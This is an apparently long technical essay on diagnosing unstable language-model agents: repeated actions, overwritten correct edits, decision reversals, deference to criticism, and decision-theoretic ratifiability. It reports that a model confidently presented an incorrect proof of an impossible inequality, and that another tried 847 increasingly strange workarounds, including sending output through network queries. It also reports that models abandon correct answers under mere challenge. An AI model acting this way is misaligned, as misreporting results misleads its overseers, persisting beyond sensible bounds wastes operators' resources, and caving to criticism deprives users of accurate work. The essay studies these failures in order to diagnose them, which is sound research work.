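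The fourth step uses direct preference optimization, a standard way of training a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, p₀ is the probability the original model gives it, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.05, controls how far the model must move from the original before the loss becomes small. When training starts, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69.

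In the training logs, the average log-probability of the good action fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the bad action fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The bracketed term, which is the difference between these two changes, is therefore −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9. Multiplying it by 0.05 gives about 4.2, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.014. Nearly all the improvement came from making the repeated action less likely. A model trained only to imitate the good actions still looped in 37.7% of runs.

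The table compares DeLoop with other remedies for Qwen3-8B. All rows except the first use compression.

| Method | Runs with a repeat | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Ordinary summary | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summary with a ledger of actions | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| Retrieval of old steps from a memory store | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
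| Self-criticism when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Blocker for duplicate calls | 46.7%, counting refused calls | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with pairs from other tasks added | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

The blocker refuses any call the agent has made before and returns the old result with a warning. With the blocker, only 5.7% of runs executed a repeated call, but the agent still proposed one in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without it. The operator pays for the model to write each refused call. A blocker this strict would also harm software repair, because it would refuse to rerun a test after an edit and return the old failure. Asking the model to criticise its own work when it seemed stuck changed almost nothing.

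DeLoop cut repeats by far the most, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its runs on those tasks, the same share that the untrained agent solved in 13.0 steps. So for this model, the extra steps mostly cost money without changing the result.

Looping runs failed more often than other runs in all six Qwen3 and Gemini models compared. If repeats caused most of the extra failures for Qwen3-8B, removing them should have raised its success rate noticeably, but it did not. A better explanation is that difficult tasks lead to both repeats and failure. Training only on pairs from other kinds of task also supports this explanation, since it raised success to 31.3% while 55.3% of runs still looped.

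Larger models gained more. Qwen3-14B went from 45.1% to 52.3% of tasks solved and Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%, recovering most of what they had lost to compression. Repeats may do more harm in models that could otherwise finish the task. In AppWorld, however, the version of DeLoop with added pairs cut Qwen3-8B's looping runs from 73.7% to 40.9%, while its success rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8%.

An agent can also loop less by taking fewer actions. Suppose each action after a compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, and the agent averages no more than ε repeats per task. It then averages at most ε/δ such actions per task, which is two when δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5. DeLoop shortened runs sharply, and at points where the untrained agent had repeated itself, the share of samples in which the agent declared the task finished rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. But shorter runs don't fully explain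 the drop in repeats, because the share of repeats among the sixth to tenth steps of a run also fell, from 22.3% to 4.1%.

The training also discouraged some useful actions. At points where retrying was reasonable, the trained agent retried in 36.1% of samples, down from 51.7%. An operator who trains an agent this way should check that it still reruns tests and polls slow jobs.

### Correct work that the agent destroys

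Repeats waste steps but leave the work intact, while an agent that overwrites a correct edit loses good work. Lost memory is again an obvious possible cause. Liu and colleagues' EditReversion pattern counts all undone edits, whether or not they were correct. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether edits were correct by comparing them with the reference patch, the fix that a project's developers had accepted.

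They analysed 16,758 trajectories from three agent programs and seven models. With SWE-agent and OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in Python software, 60–69% of the stronger models' failures came after the agent had edited the right functions. Finding the fault was usually not the problem. The researchers then sorted 914 such failures, all from SWE-agent, by how closely the edits matched the reference patch and how often the agent had edited the relevant file. Two of their categories concern an agent that loses its own progress:

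- In Confused Thrashing (266 failures, 29.1%), the agent tries to edit the right file at least three times and none of the edits survives in the final patch.
- In Near-Correct Corrupted (97 failures, 10.6%), an edit overlaps with more than half of the reference patch, and a later edit overwrites or breaks it.

Kim and colleagues call these together Coherence Collapse, which accounts for 39.7% of the 914 failures. The share was 32.3% in a second set that also included Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

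The categories are rougher than their definitions suggest. The published sorting rule counts edits and measures overlap but does not check whether an edit survived, so an agent that made three wrong but steadily improving edits could count as thrashing. A second researcher who labelled 100 failures by hand agreed with the rule on 77%, and on 90% when the categories were merged into three. In the ten remaining disagreements, the researcher saw a collapse that the rule had missed. A closer comparison of the 97 near-correct cases found that 5 edits were identical to the reference patch, 25 were close to it, 66 partly matched it and 1 was different. So an agent certainly had a correct fix and lost it in 5 cases and plausibly did in 25, while many of the other edits may never have worked.

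One of the five is a run by Qwen3-32B on a fault in Django, a framework for building websites. Django attached a length check to a text field even when the field had no maximum length. The reference patch adds one condition so that Django attaches the check only if a maximum exists. At turn 34 the agent wrote exactly this fix. Fourteen steps later it attempted the fix again, replacing a larger block of text, and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. The patch it submitted contained only a script for reproducing the error.

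The log doesn't show whether the agent had lost track of the edit at turn 34 or remembered it and wanted to improve it. An investigator could test this by restoring the files as they stood just before the second attempt, adding the earlier edit and its result to the end of the prompt, and checking whether the agent still rewrites the line.

### What run length rules out

If long histories were the cause, both kinds of collapse should be more common in longer runs. Thrashing rose from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. But near-correct work that the agent later corrupted stayed at about 10–11% in every quarter, and its correlation with run length was 0.001.

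The flat figure counts against the idea that agents corrupt good work mainly because their histories have grown too long. It does not rule out memory loss, since an agent can lose a crucial record in a short run too. The figures also cover only failures, so if longer runs fail more often, corruption could still be more common in long runs overall. But the median gap between the near-correct edit and the edit that spoiled it was only six steps, which makes it less likely that the agent had forgotten the earlier edit in a typical case.

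The rise in thrashing is harder to interpret because repeated failed edits may be what makes a run long. The definition also requires at least three edits, and very short runs have little room for that many. In one run with thrashing, GPT-5 edited a date-parsing file twice, then failed at two more edits because its own changes had removed the text it was trying to replace. It then gave up and changed an unrelated file. Showing the agent the current file before each edit would test whether relying on an outdated version caused the later failures.

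### What the checkpoint result shows

Kim and colleagues applied each of the five exact edits to the original code and ran the benchmark's full tests. All five passed, so a checkpoint (a saved copy of the work at that moment) would have preserved a correct fix in each case.

The result shows that these agents had solved the task and then undone the solution, but not how often checkpoints would help. The five cases are about 0.5% of the 914 failures, and the researchers found them by looking for matches with the reference patch. An edit identical to a patch that passes the tests should pass them too, so running the tests mostly confirmed that the matches were real. No agent ran with checkpoints switched on. The researchers also tried to test the 25 close matches, but their reconstructed patches often didn't apply properly, so the results were unusable.

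An operator fixing a new fault has no reference patch, so the program must identify edits worth saving some other way. Kim and colleagues suggest saving any edit that passes the tests. The simplest version of their design runs the benchmark's own tests for the fault after every relevant edit, which could require 10 to 40 times as many test runs. For a newly reported fault, usually no one has written those tests yet.

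## Testing whether the model's judgement is unstable

An agent that reverses a decision even with its full history in the prompt may be switching at random between two options it rates about equally. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program picks each word at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different action each time. The investigator needs to know how often the agent would switch by chance alone before looking for a deeper cause.

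### The switching that chance produces

Suppose an agent has two options, A and B, and picks afresh at every step, choosing B with probability q. It switches when it picks A and then B, or B and then A. Each of these has probability q(1 − q), so:

share of steps with a switch = 2q(1 − q)

If the agent picks B with probability q = 0.3 on each step, it switches on 42% of steps. At q = 0.05 it switches on 9.5%, mostly by picking B once and going straight back to A. With two options, the average rate peaks at 50%, when q = 0.5. With more than two, the rate is 1 minus the sum of the options' squared probabilities.

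To estimate q, the investigator reruns one saved state many times, as in the test for lost memory, and counts how often the model picks B. If it picks B in 6 of 20 reruns, the estimate is 0.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.52, so the expected switching rate could be anywhere from 25% to 50%. If it picks B in 30 of 100 reruns, that range narrows to between 34% and 48%. Twenty reruns can therefore show that an agent is undecided, but they give little evidence about whether it switches more than chance predicts.

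The reruns also need to use the original run's temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so nearly all reruns agree even if the decision was close.

Anthropic reports a similar measure for Claude Mythos Preview, a successor to Opus 4.6. It asked the model to choose between pairs of situations, repeating each question 30 times with varied wording and order. The model's answer differed from its most common answer to the same question 8% of the time, and the figure was below 24% for every model compared. An agent that chose again at every step with 8% variation would switch on at most about 15% of steps. The 8% includes the effect of wording, so sampling alone probably accounts for less. The questions were also about the model's preferences, and the options in a software task may be more or less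 evenly balanced.

Real agents rarely choose afresh, because they can see what they chose before. Let a be the probability of moving to B after choosing A, and b the probability of moving to A after choosing B. In the long run, the agent chooses B on a share a/(a + b) of steps and switches on a share 2ab/(a + b). Three agents that all choose B 30% of the time can behave very differently:

| a (A to B) | b (B to A) | Share of steps on B | Share of steps with a switch |
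|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 30% | 4% |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.40 | 0.93 | 30% | 56% |

The first agent tends to keep its current choice, and the third tends to reverse the choice it has just made. The second ignores its history, and its a and b add up to 1. The investigator should therefore rerun two saved states, one from just after the agent chose A and one from just after it chose B. If the sum is well below 1, the earlier choice makes the agent more likely to choose the same option again. If it is well above 1, something makes the agent more likely to switch.

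### Sticking with an answer because it is one's own

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how seeing its earlier answer affects whether a model changes it. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on questions with two possible answers, such as the latitude of a town. A second prompt then gave the model a chance to change its answer. This prompt showed the first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. It also included advice from a fictional second model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The researchers set both the advice and the adviser's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%.

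When the prompt included neither the model's first answer nor any advice, only sampling and small differences in the prompt could make the model change its answer. The published averages imply that it did so on about 12% of questions. When the prompt included the first answer but no advice, the model never changed its answer. Including the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this added no new information about the question.

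The researchers then tested whether the model was blindly copying the answer it was shown. They gave it a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer, so it was not blindly copying. The effect also persisted when the prompt supplied all the facts about invented cities, so the model was not simply trusting text in the prompt over facts it had learned in training.

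Seeing an answer made the model more likely to keep it only when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, the model changed it in 33.2% of cases, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

This gives an operator a reason to check how the program words an agent's history. A summary that refers to "a previous attempt" may make the agent more likely to abandon its own plan, even if the summary keeps every fact. Kumaran and colleagues did not test agents or summaries, but an operator can easily test this by rewriting that phrase and rerunning the saved state.

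### Giving way to criticism

The model never changed its visible answer unprompted. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 39.2% of cases where it could see its first answer and in 85.0% of cases where it could not.

Some of those changes were reasonable. If the model is 80% sure of B and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks A, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

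P(B is right) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should become less sure but stay with B. In general, an ideal reasoner with two options should give up an answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found the confidence below which the model switched more than half the time, with its first answer hidden:

| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Ideal switching point | Observed switching point |
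|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the adviser is right half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than chance, yet its disagreement was enough to overturn answers in which the model had 70% confidence. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice only 1.1 times as far.

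Developers commonly train models on human approval, which can teach them to agree with the user. This may explain part of the result, but if it were the only cause, Gemma should also have overvalued agreement, and it barely did. The researchers therefore propose a separate oversensitivity to contradiction. GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed the same oversensitivity. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured its own answers when they were visible, but the researchers could not measure its confidence.

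In an earlier experiment, called FlipFlop, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged models' answers with follow-ups that contained almost no information. *Are You Sure?* reports the results for ten models answering classification questions, with 67,640 runs across seven tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. The models' most probable next word was always chosen, so random sampling explains little of these changes.

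The wording of the challenge strongly affected how often the models changed their answers. They did so in 27.3% of cases after "Are you sure?" Adding "I don't think so" in front raised the figure to 57.3%, and a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong raised it to 54.4%. Every phrase cast some doubt on the answer, so the experiment does not show how often the models would have changed their answers after a neutral request to repeat them.

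Models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but accuracy still fell because most first answers were right. GPT-4 began with about 88% correct and changed 10.4% of its correct answers, which lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. It changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, but there were so few of these that it could regain at most 3.5 points. Adding an "are you sure?" step to a mostly reliable agent should lower its accuracy for the same reason.

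These are old models, and GPT-4 already changed only 12.8% of its answers, compared with 61.6% for Claude 1.3. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem has lessened but not disappeared. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* describes self-doubt that persists in reasoning models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports more stability in interviews where the interviewer pushed the model towards a positive or negative view of its own circumstances. The push moved the model's rating of its situation by 0.35 points, compared with more than 0.9 for every earlier model tested. But a model that holds steady on opinions about itself can still give up a correct line of code when a reviewer objects, so operators need to test for that directly.

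### When the output contradicts the reasoning

In Anthropic's triangle example of answer thrashing, the model's working mostly supports 24, although its alternation between 24 and 48 looks like extreme indecision. One line of algebra gives 48, but the model repeatedly calculates 24 and then writes 48 as its answer. If the model had really changed its mind, it would have found an error or weighed the evidence differently.

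Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 traces the source of the 48 with an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity associated with a concept. The graph showed that a feature for saying "48" contributed to the output and was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which puts a model's internal activity into words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Both results come from a single transcript, and they fit the explanation that the model had memorised the wrongly rewarded 48 and that this memory competed with its calculation.

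The researchers also found that features related to panic, frustration and admitting mistakes were active during thrashing. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, but this doesn't measure how often thrashing occurred, because the feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress.

Two months later, Anthropic gave a frequency for thrashing in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. It occurred in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of around 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Usually the model recovered and gave the right answer, but sometimes it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

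Anthropic also revised its explanation in the card, because wrong labels could not account for the model thrashing over things like variable names in code. It now suspects that memorised sequences in general are the cause. *Answer Thrashing*, an outside summary of the card, describes a case in which the model tried to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". In a coding agent, this could show up as a series of edits to one line, each correcting the last. Averaged over 40 episodes, internal signals for stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong word and fell once the model recovered. The averages don't establish whether these signals help to cause thrashing.

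In a superficially similar transcript in the Opus 4.8 card, the decision itself kept changing. While deciding which local host names its code should accept, the model announces a "FINAL" choice, adds another name, declares that final as well, and eventually returns to the first version. It seems to have been able to write either version without trouble, but it kept reopening the question. Anthropic calls this sustained uncertainty, which was more common early in the training of Opus 4.8 than in previous models but had declined by the end. Nothing in training penalised the model for expressing doubt, so Anthropic believes the doubt itself decreased.

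Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports no such rise in uncertainty, but it does report more outbursts of frustration. These also became rarer during training, and Anthropic remains unsure of their cause. Anger in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the model is undecided. Thrashing is also a poor first explanation for a deployed agent's behaviour, since it was very rare even in training and Anthropic does not expect it to occur at an appreciable rate in real use.

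### Too much reasoning and too little

An obvious remedy for sustained uncertainty in a transcript is to let the model reason less. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron et al., 2025) supports this for some agents. Cuadron and colleagues examined 4,018 runs of software-repair agents and had a model score each run on how much the agent relied on its own reasoning when it could have tried something and looked at the result. Some agents planned at length without acting. Others issued several actions at once without waiting for feedback, or ended the task because they had predicted the outcome, without checking it.

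Runs with higher scores succeeded less often, and reasoning models scored higher than other models. As with repeats, task difficulty may explain part of the link between score and success. Whatever the cause, the score is useful for selecting runs, because choosing the run with the lower score improved success by almost 30% and cut computing costs by 43%.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues, found that o1-style reasoning models often dropped a promising approach before following it through, especially on hard mathematics problems. The researchers made words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", less likely during generation. Accuracy rose without retraining, so at least some of the switches had been premature.

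A cap on reasoning would help an agent that deliberates when it could run a test, but it could harm one that abandons good ideas too early, because that agent needs to spend longer on each idea. The investigator can find out which applies by rerunning the agent from a saved state, once with a smaller reasoning budget and once with an instruction to finish the current approach before considering another.

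Neither remedy would have helped in a case from Anthropic's Mythos Preview card. The model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, trying increasingly strange workarounds, such as sending the output through network queries. The attempts varied, so a rule that looks for exact repeats would miss many of them. The model showed poor judgement by not stopping, but its goal never changed, and repairing the tool would have ended the loop.

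In a second case, the model had to prove an inequality that could not be proved. It said it was giving up but kept trying. It then settled on a trivial version of the problem and reworked it 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof. Measures of indecision would flag this run, but the cause was an impossible task, and an investigator should check whether the task is possible before changing the model.

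### Telling the causes apart

Sampling noise, deference to criticism and a conflict left over from training can all produce the same log. An investigator can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time in the saved state and comparing how the model responds.

The first test is to rerun the agent from the same state about 50 times at the original temperature. If both options appear often, the agent is close to undecided, and the two-state formula gives the expected switching rate.

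The next test is to rerun the agent without the criticism, meaning any message that expresses doubt without giving a reason, whether it comes from a user, a second agent or an automatic prompt to double-check. A failed test is evidence, so it stays in. A neutral message of the same length should replace the criticism to keep the prompt's layout the same. If the agent drops its plan in 34 of 50 reruns with a reviewer's comment that the plan "looks wrong", and in 4 of 50 without it, the comment explains most of the reversals. If the counts are 21 and 19, the comment explains almost none of them.

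The next step is to hide who gave the earlier answer. One version of the prompt credits the answer to another model, and a second removes it. If the agent switches more often in both versions than in the original, recognising the answer as its own had made it less likely to switch. This step matters most when the agent seems stable, because it may be keeping the plan only because the plan is its own, rather than for a good reason.

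To detect a conflict from training, an investigator can compare the model's working with its output. If the reasoning repeatedly supports one answer and the model keeps writing another, the investigator can change the details that the model could have memorised. In the triangle problem, new side lengths would change the correct area, and the model should be less likely to write 48. In code, the investigator can rename the variable.

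| Change to the saved state | Sampling noise | Deference to criticism | Conflict from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both options appear | Agent usually drops its answer | The same unwanted word returns |
| Criticism removed | Little change | Far fewer reversals | Little change |
| Earlier answer credited to another model | Often more switching | Often more switching | Little change |
| Numbers or names changed | Little change | Little change | Unwanted word disappears |

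The entries are predictions based on the experiments above, which tested the causes separately and mostly outside agents. In practice, the causes overlap. Kumaran and colleagues found that criticism swayed the model most easily when its initial confidence was low, so an agent that is close to undecided will also tend to defer to criticism. Removing the criticism would make such an agent change its choice less often, but it would not make the agent more confident in that choice.

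The remedies differ as well. For noise, an operator can sample the decision several times and keep the majority choice, though this adds little when the options are about equally good. For deference, the program can require a critic to supply evidence, such as a failing test, before the agent reopens a decision. For a memorised sequence, the agent can store the computed value in a variable and have the program insert it, so the model never has to generate it.

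None of these causes fits an agent that nearly always moves to B when rerun from a state in which it has just chosen A, and nearly always moves to A when rerun from a state in which it has just chosen B. Suppose also that neither prompt contains criticism and that the agent's reasoning matches its output each time. Both a and b are then close to 1, and the agent switches at almost every step, while independent choices would switch at most 50% of the time on average. The agent's judgement is consistent in each state, but making either choice leads it to favour the other, so the investigator has to examine the options.

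## Testing whether any option is ratifiable

If choosing A makes an agent favour B, and choosing B makes it favour A, the decision itself may have no stable answer. An investigator can check this with a little arithmetic, given the payoffs and an estimate of what each choice reveals about the world.

### Death in Damascus

Tereza's dilemma is a variant of a story that Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) quotes the original. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows about Death's appointment book and its reliable predictions.

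Causal decision theory is the rule that a chooser should take the option with the highest causal expected utility. If the man follows it, he will, like Tereza, prefer whichever city he is not leaning towards.

### Jeffrey's test

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of ratifiability in the 1983 edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, notes that Jeffrey gave no precise definition and supplies one based on causal expected utility:

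U(B | A) = sum over states of P(state | A) × U(B, state)

U(B | A) is the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the probabilities the chooser holds on the supposition that she has chosen A. Option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B.

Both sides of the comparison use the same probabilities. Comparing U(A | A) with U(B | B) is an easy mistake, and it gives each option its own probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses that comparison. It is the rule that a chooser should take the option she would be happiest to learn she had taken.

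U(B | A) is the utility of doing B after choosing A, which makes sense only if deciding and acting are separate. Jeffrey refers to the beliefs an agent would have "if he finally decided to perform that act". A man who has decided on Aleppo expects Death to be there, but he is still in Damascus and can stay. In a language-model agent, the decision is the point where its reasoning settles on an option, and the act is the tool call that follows.

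The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised an early objection based on this gap between decision and act. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If the players are clones and one decides to cooperate but then slips into betrayal, the other has probably slipped too, so the act can be evidence about the other player even after the decision is known. Skyrms's formula avoids this problem by using only the probabilities given a decision to do A, even when evaluating B. For an agent that nearly always carries out its plan, the difference is small.

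In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz finds some merit in the view that the real options are decisions, because a decision has consequences of its own. Deciding to go to Aleppo means hiring a horse and packing, and the traveller may never arrive. Likewise, if an agent has to copy data before it can move to another server, the payoff for deciding to move should account for the resources used in copying and the chance that the copying fails.

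### Two servers

Suppose many copies of an agent must each send a job to server A or server B, without seeing which server the others choose. For simplicity, assume the others all choose the same server, which becomes crowded and slow. Server A slows down less when crowded.

| This copy's choice | Others on A | Others on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 |

Let r be the probability that the others choose as this copy does, whichever server it picks. Supposing that it has chosen A, the others are on A with probability r:

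U(A | A) = 5r + 10(1 − r) = 10 − 5r

U(B | A) = 10r + 0(1 − r) = 10r

A fails the test when 10r is greater than 10 − 5r, which happens when r exceeds 2/3. Supposing instead that this copy has chosen B, the others are on B with probability r:

U(B | B) = 0r + 10(1 − r) = 10 − 10r

U(A | B) = 10r + 5(1 − r) = 5 + 5r

B is not ratifiable when 5 + 5r > 10 − 10r, or r > 1/3. Both servers are therefore ratifiable up to r = 1/3, only A is ratifiable from there up to 2/3, and neither is ratifiable above 2/3.

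At r = 0.9, a copy that has chosen A values A at 5.5 and B at 9, so it prefers B. A copy that has chosen B values B at 1 and A at 9.5, so it prefers A. At r = 0.5, a copy's choice gives it no information about the others, so it values A at 7.5 and B at 5 whichever it has chosen, and it can settle on A.

Both thresholds come from one break-even point. If p is the probability that the others are on A, then A is worth 10 − 5p and B is worth 10p, and the two are equal at p = 2/3. Choosing A sets p to r, and choosing B sets it to 1 − r. Neither server is ratifiable when choosing A raises p above 2/3 and choosing B lowers it below 2/3.

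The same method shows that Death needs little predictive power to leave Tereza without a ratifiable option. Staying and fleeing are equally good for her when the probability that Death is in Damascus is 0.55. If he is equally accurate about both cities, neither option is ratifiable once he is right more than 55% of the time.

### What makes a decision unstable

For a decision to have no ratifiable option, apart from random draws between options, three conditions must hold:

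- The choice is evidence about a state of the world that it does not influence.
- No option dominates, meaning that none is at least as good as every alternative in every state.
- The evidence counts against whichever option the chooser picks, strongly enough to make another option better.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, meets the first condition but not the second. A closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and an open box contains $1,000. The chooser can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A highly accurate predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory (2026)* sets out one of Nozick's two lines of reasoning, which is that people who take only the closed box usually find the million, while people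 who take both usually find it empty. The other is that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always adds $1,000.

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box and causal decision theory recommends taking both. Only taking both is ratifiable, because it is worth $1,000 more whichever choice the agent supposes she will make. A causal reasoner therefore has no reason to change her mind, however good the predictor is. Armendt notes that growing confidence that she will take both boxes gives her no reason to think she should do otherwise.

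In a coordination game, choosing an act is evidence that it is the better one. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who predicts which of two acts the chooser will pick and rewards that act. The first act is worth 1 if predicted, the second is worth 2 if predicted, and an unpredicted act is worth nothing. If the demon predicts perfectly, both acts are ratifiable.

| Problem | Supposing the first option | Supposing the second option | Ratifiable |
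|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, r = 0.9 | A 5.5, B 9 | A 9.5, B 1 | Neither |
| Newcomb, predictor 99% accurate | One box $990,000, both $991,000 | One box $10,000, both $11,000 | Taking both |
| Nice demon, always right | First 1, second 0 | First 0, second 2 | Both |

### Objections to the test

Philosophers have mainly criticised the use of ratifiability as a rule for choosing. One complaint is that the rule gives no advice when no option is ratifiable. Finding that no option is ratifiable still helps an investigator, because it identifies a possible cause of the reversals, but it doesn't settle what the agent should choose.

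A more serious complaint, which Schwarz credits to Skyrms, is that the only ratifiable option can be a bad one. Schwarz imagines a near-perfect predictor that fills a black box and a white box. If it predicted that the chooser would open the black box, it put $1,000,000 in the white box and $2 in the black box. If it predicted white, it put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white box. The chooser may also open neither box and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw that, it left both boxes empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable option, yet opening either box would almost certainly yield at least a dollar.

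This example also shows that finding one ratifiable option doesn't rule out instability. A chooser who leans towards either the white or the black box will prefer the other, so she could alternate between them without ever considering the third option. With more than two options, the investigator should suppose that the agent has chosen each one in turn and work out which option then looks best. If this leads from white to black and back to white, the agent can oscillate between them even though another option is ratifiable.

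The test also doesn't rank the options that pass. With the nice demon, the first act passes although the second would pay twice as much. Skyrms does prove that an option has the highest causal expected utility at the moment of choice if it stays ratifiable up to that moment and the relevant probabilities change smoothly. This holds even for opening neither box, because someone certain to open neither can be almost sure that both are empty.

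### Questions to ask about a real agent

Most decisions in software repair do not meet the first condition. Suppose an agent wavers between rewriting a database query and building a cache. Its leaning towards one fix is usually not evidence of whether that fix will work. The probabilities are then the same whichever fix the agent supposes it will choose, so the options always rank in the same order and the top one is ratifiable. If the agent still reverses itself, the cause is something other than the lack of a ratifiable option.

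The investigator should therefore ask whether anything predicts the agent, copies it or responds to its policy (its general way of choosing). A scheduler that reserves server capacity based on forecasts of the agent's requests is a predictor. If it adds capacity where it expects the agent to go, choosing a server is evidence that the server has extra capacity, and the problem resembles the nice demon problem. If it gives that server's capacity to other users instead, the problem resembles Death in Damascus. An attacker who has studied the agent's past choices also responds to its policy.

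Copies are probably the most common case. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that interacting agents often run on the same family of models, partly because users choose among the few most capable ones.

A shared cause can have the same effect without any predictor or copy. Armendt discusses an example by the philosopher Andy Egan in which a woman considers shooting a rival. A brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, so deciding to shoot is evidence that she will miss. In software, a corrupted configuration file might make an agent more likely to deploy a program and also make the deployment fail.

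The payoffs should include the effects of the act itself. If server A slows down because this agent's job is large, the choice caused the slowdown, so the investigator should lower the payoff for choosing A.

To estimate what a choice reveals about the other copies, the investigator needs to measure how often they are on A when this copy chooses A and how often they are on A when it chooses B. An overall agreement rate can mislead. Suppose there is one other copy, and each copy independently chooses A 95% of the time. They agree in about 90% of runs, but the other copy is still on A 95% of the time when this copy chooses B. B is then worth 9.5 and A 5.25 whichever server this copy has chosen, so B is ratifiable. The investigator should use many different prompts, because rerunning a single prompt mostly shows independent sampling. With varied prompts, the wording of each may push all the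 copies the same way, and a copy may learn which way only from its own leaning.

Instability also depends on the probabilities the agent uses, even if they are wrong. Kundu and colleagues gave models a score for how similar another player was to them. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when the prompt said it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. An agent might therefore become unstable because its prompt exaggerates how alike the copies are, so the investigator should look for such statements.

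If neither server appears ratifiable from the figures, the investigator can remove the dependence and see whether the reversals stop. This means rerunning the agent from just after a choice of A and from just after a choice of B, with an added line stating that the others run a different model and are equally likely to be on either server. A is now worth 7.5 and B 5 in both cases. If the agent settles on A from both starting points, the dependence probably caused the alternation. A clearer choice is unlikely to explain the change, because the gap of 2.5 is smaller than the gaps of 3.5 and 8.5 that favoured switching at r = 0.9. If the agent keeps alternating, the lack of a ratifiable option was not the main cause.

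Copies can also alternate simply because each responds to new evidence but wrongly assumes that the others will stay where they are. If they all see that server A is slow, they may all move to B, find it slow, and move back. In the log, a report of a slow server comes before every such move, whereas decision instability can appear as switching within the reasoning before any job has run.

### How language models choose in such problems

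Whether a model is vulnerable depends on how it reasons about its copies. At r = 0.9, an evidential reasoner calculates a value of 5.5 for A and 1 for B, so it stays with A. A model that ignores the similarity is also stable, because its own leaning never changes its estimate of where the others are. A model is unstable when it treats its leaning as evidence about the others and then evaluates its options causally.

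Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this criticism of causal decision theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their version of Death in Damascus, fleeing costs $1,000 and Death correctly predicts which city the agent will pick. They consider it obvious that the agent should stay and save the money, but a causal reasoner who expects to stay will want to flee. Their alternative, functional decision theory, tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of every process that runs the same decision procedure, including a predictor's model of the agent. For copies that all run the same procedure, it also favours server A, because 5 on a crowded A is better than 0 on a crowded B.

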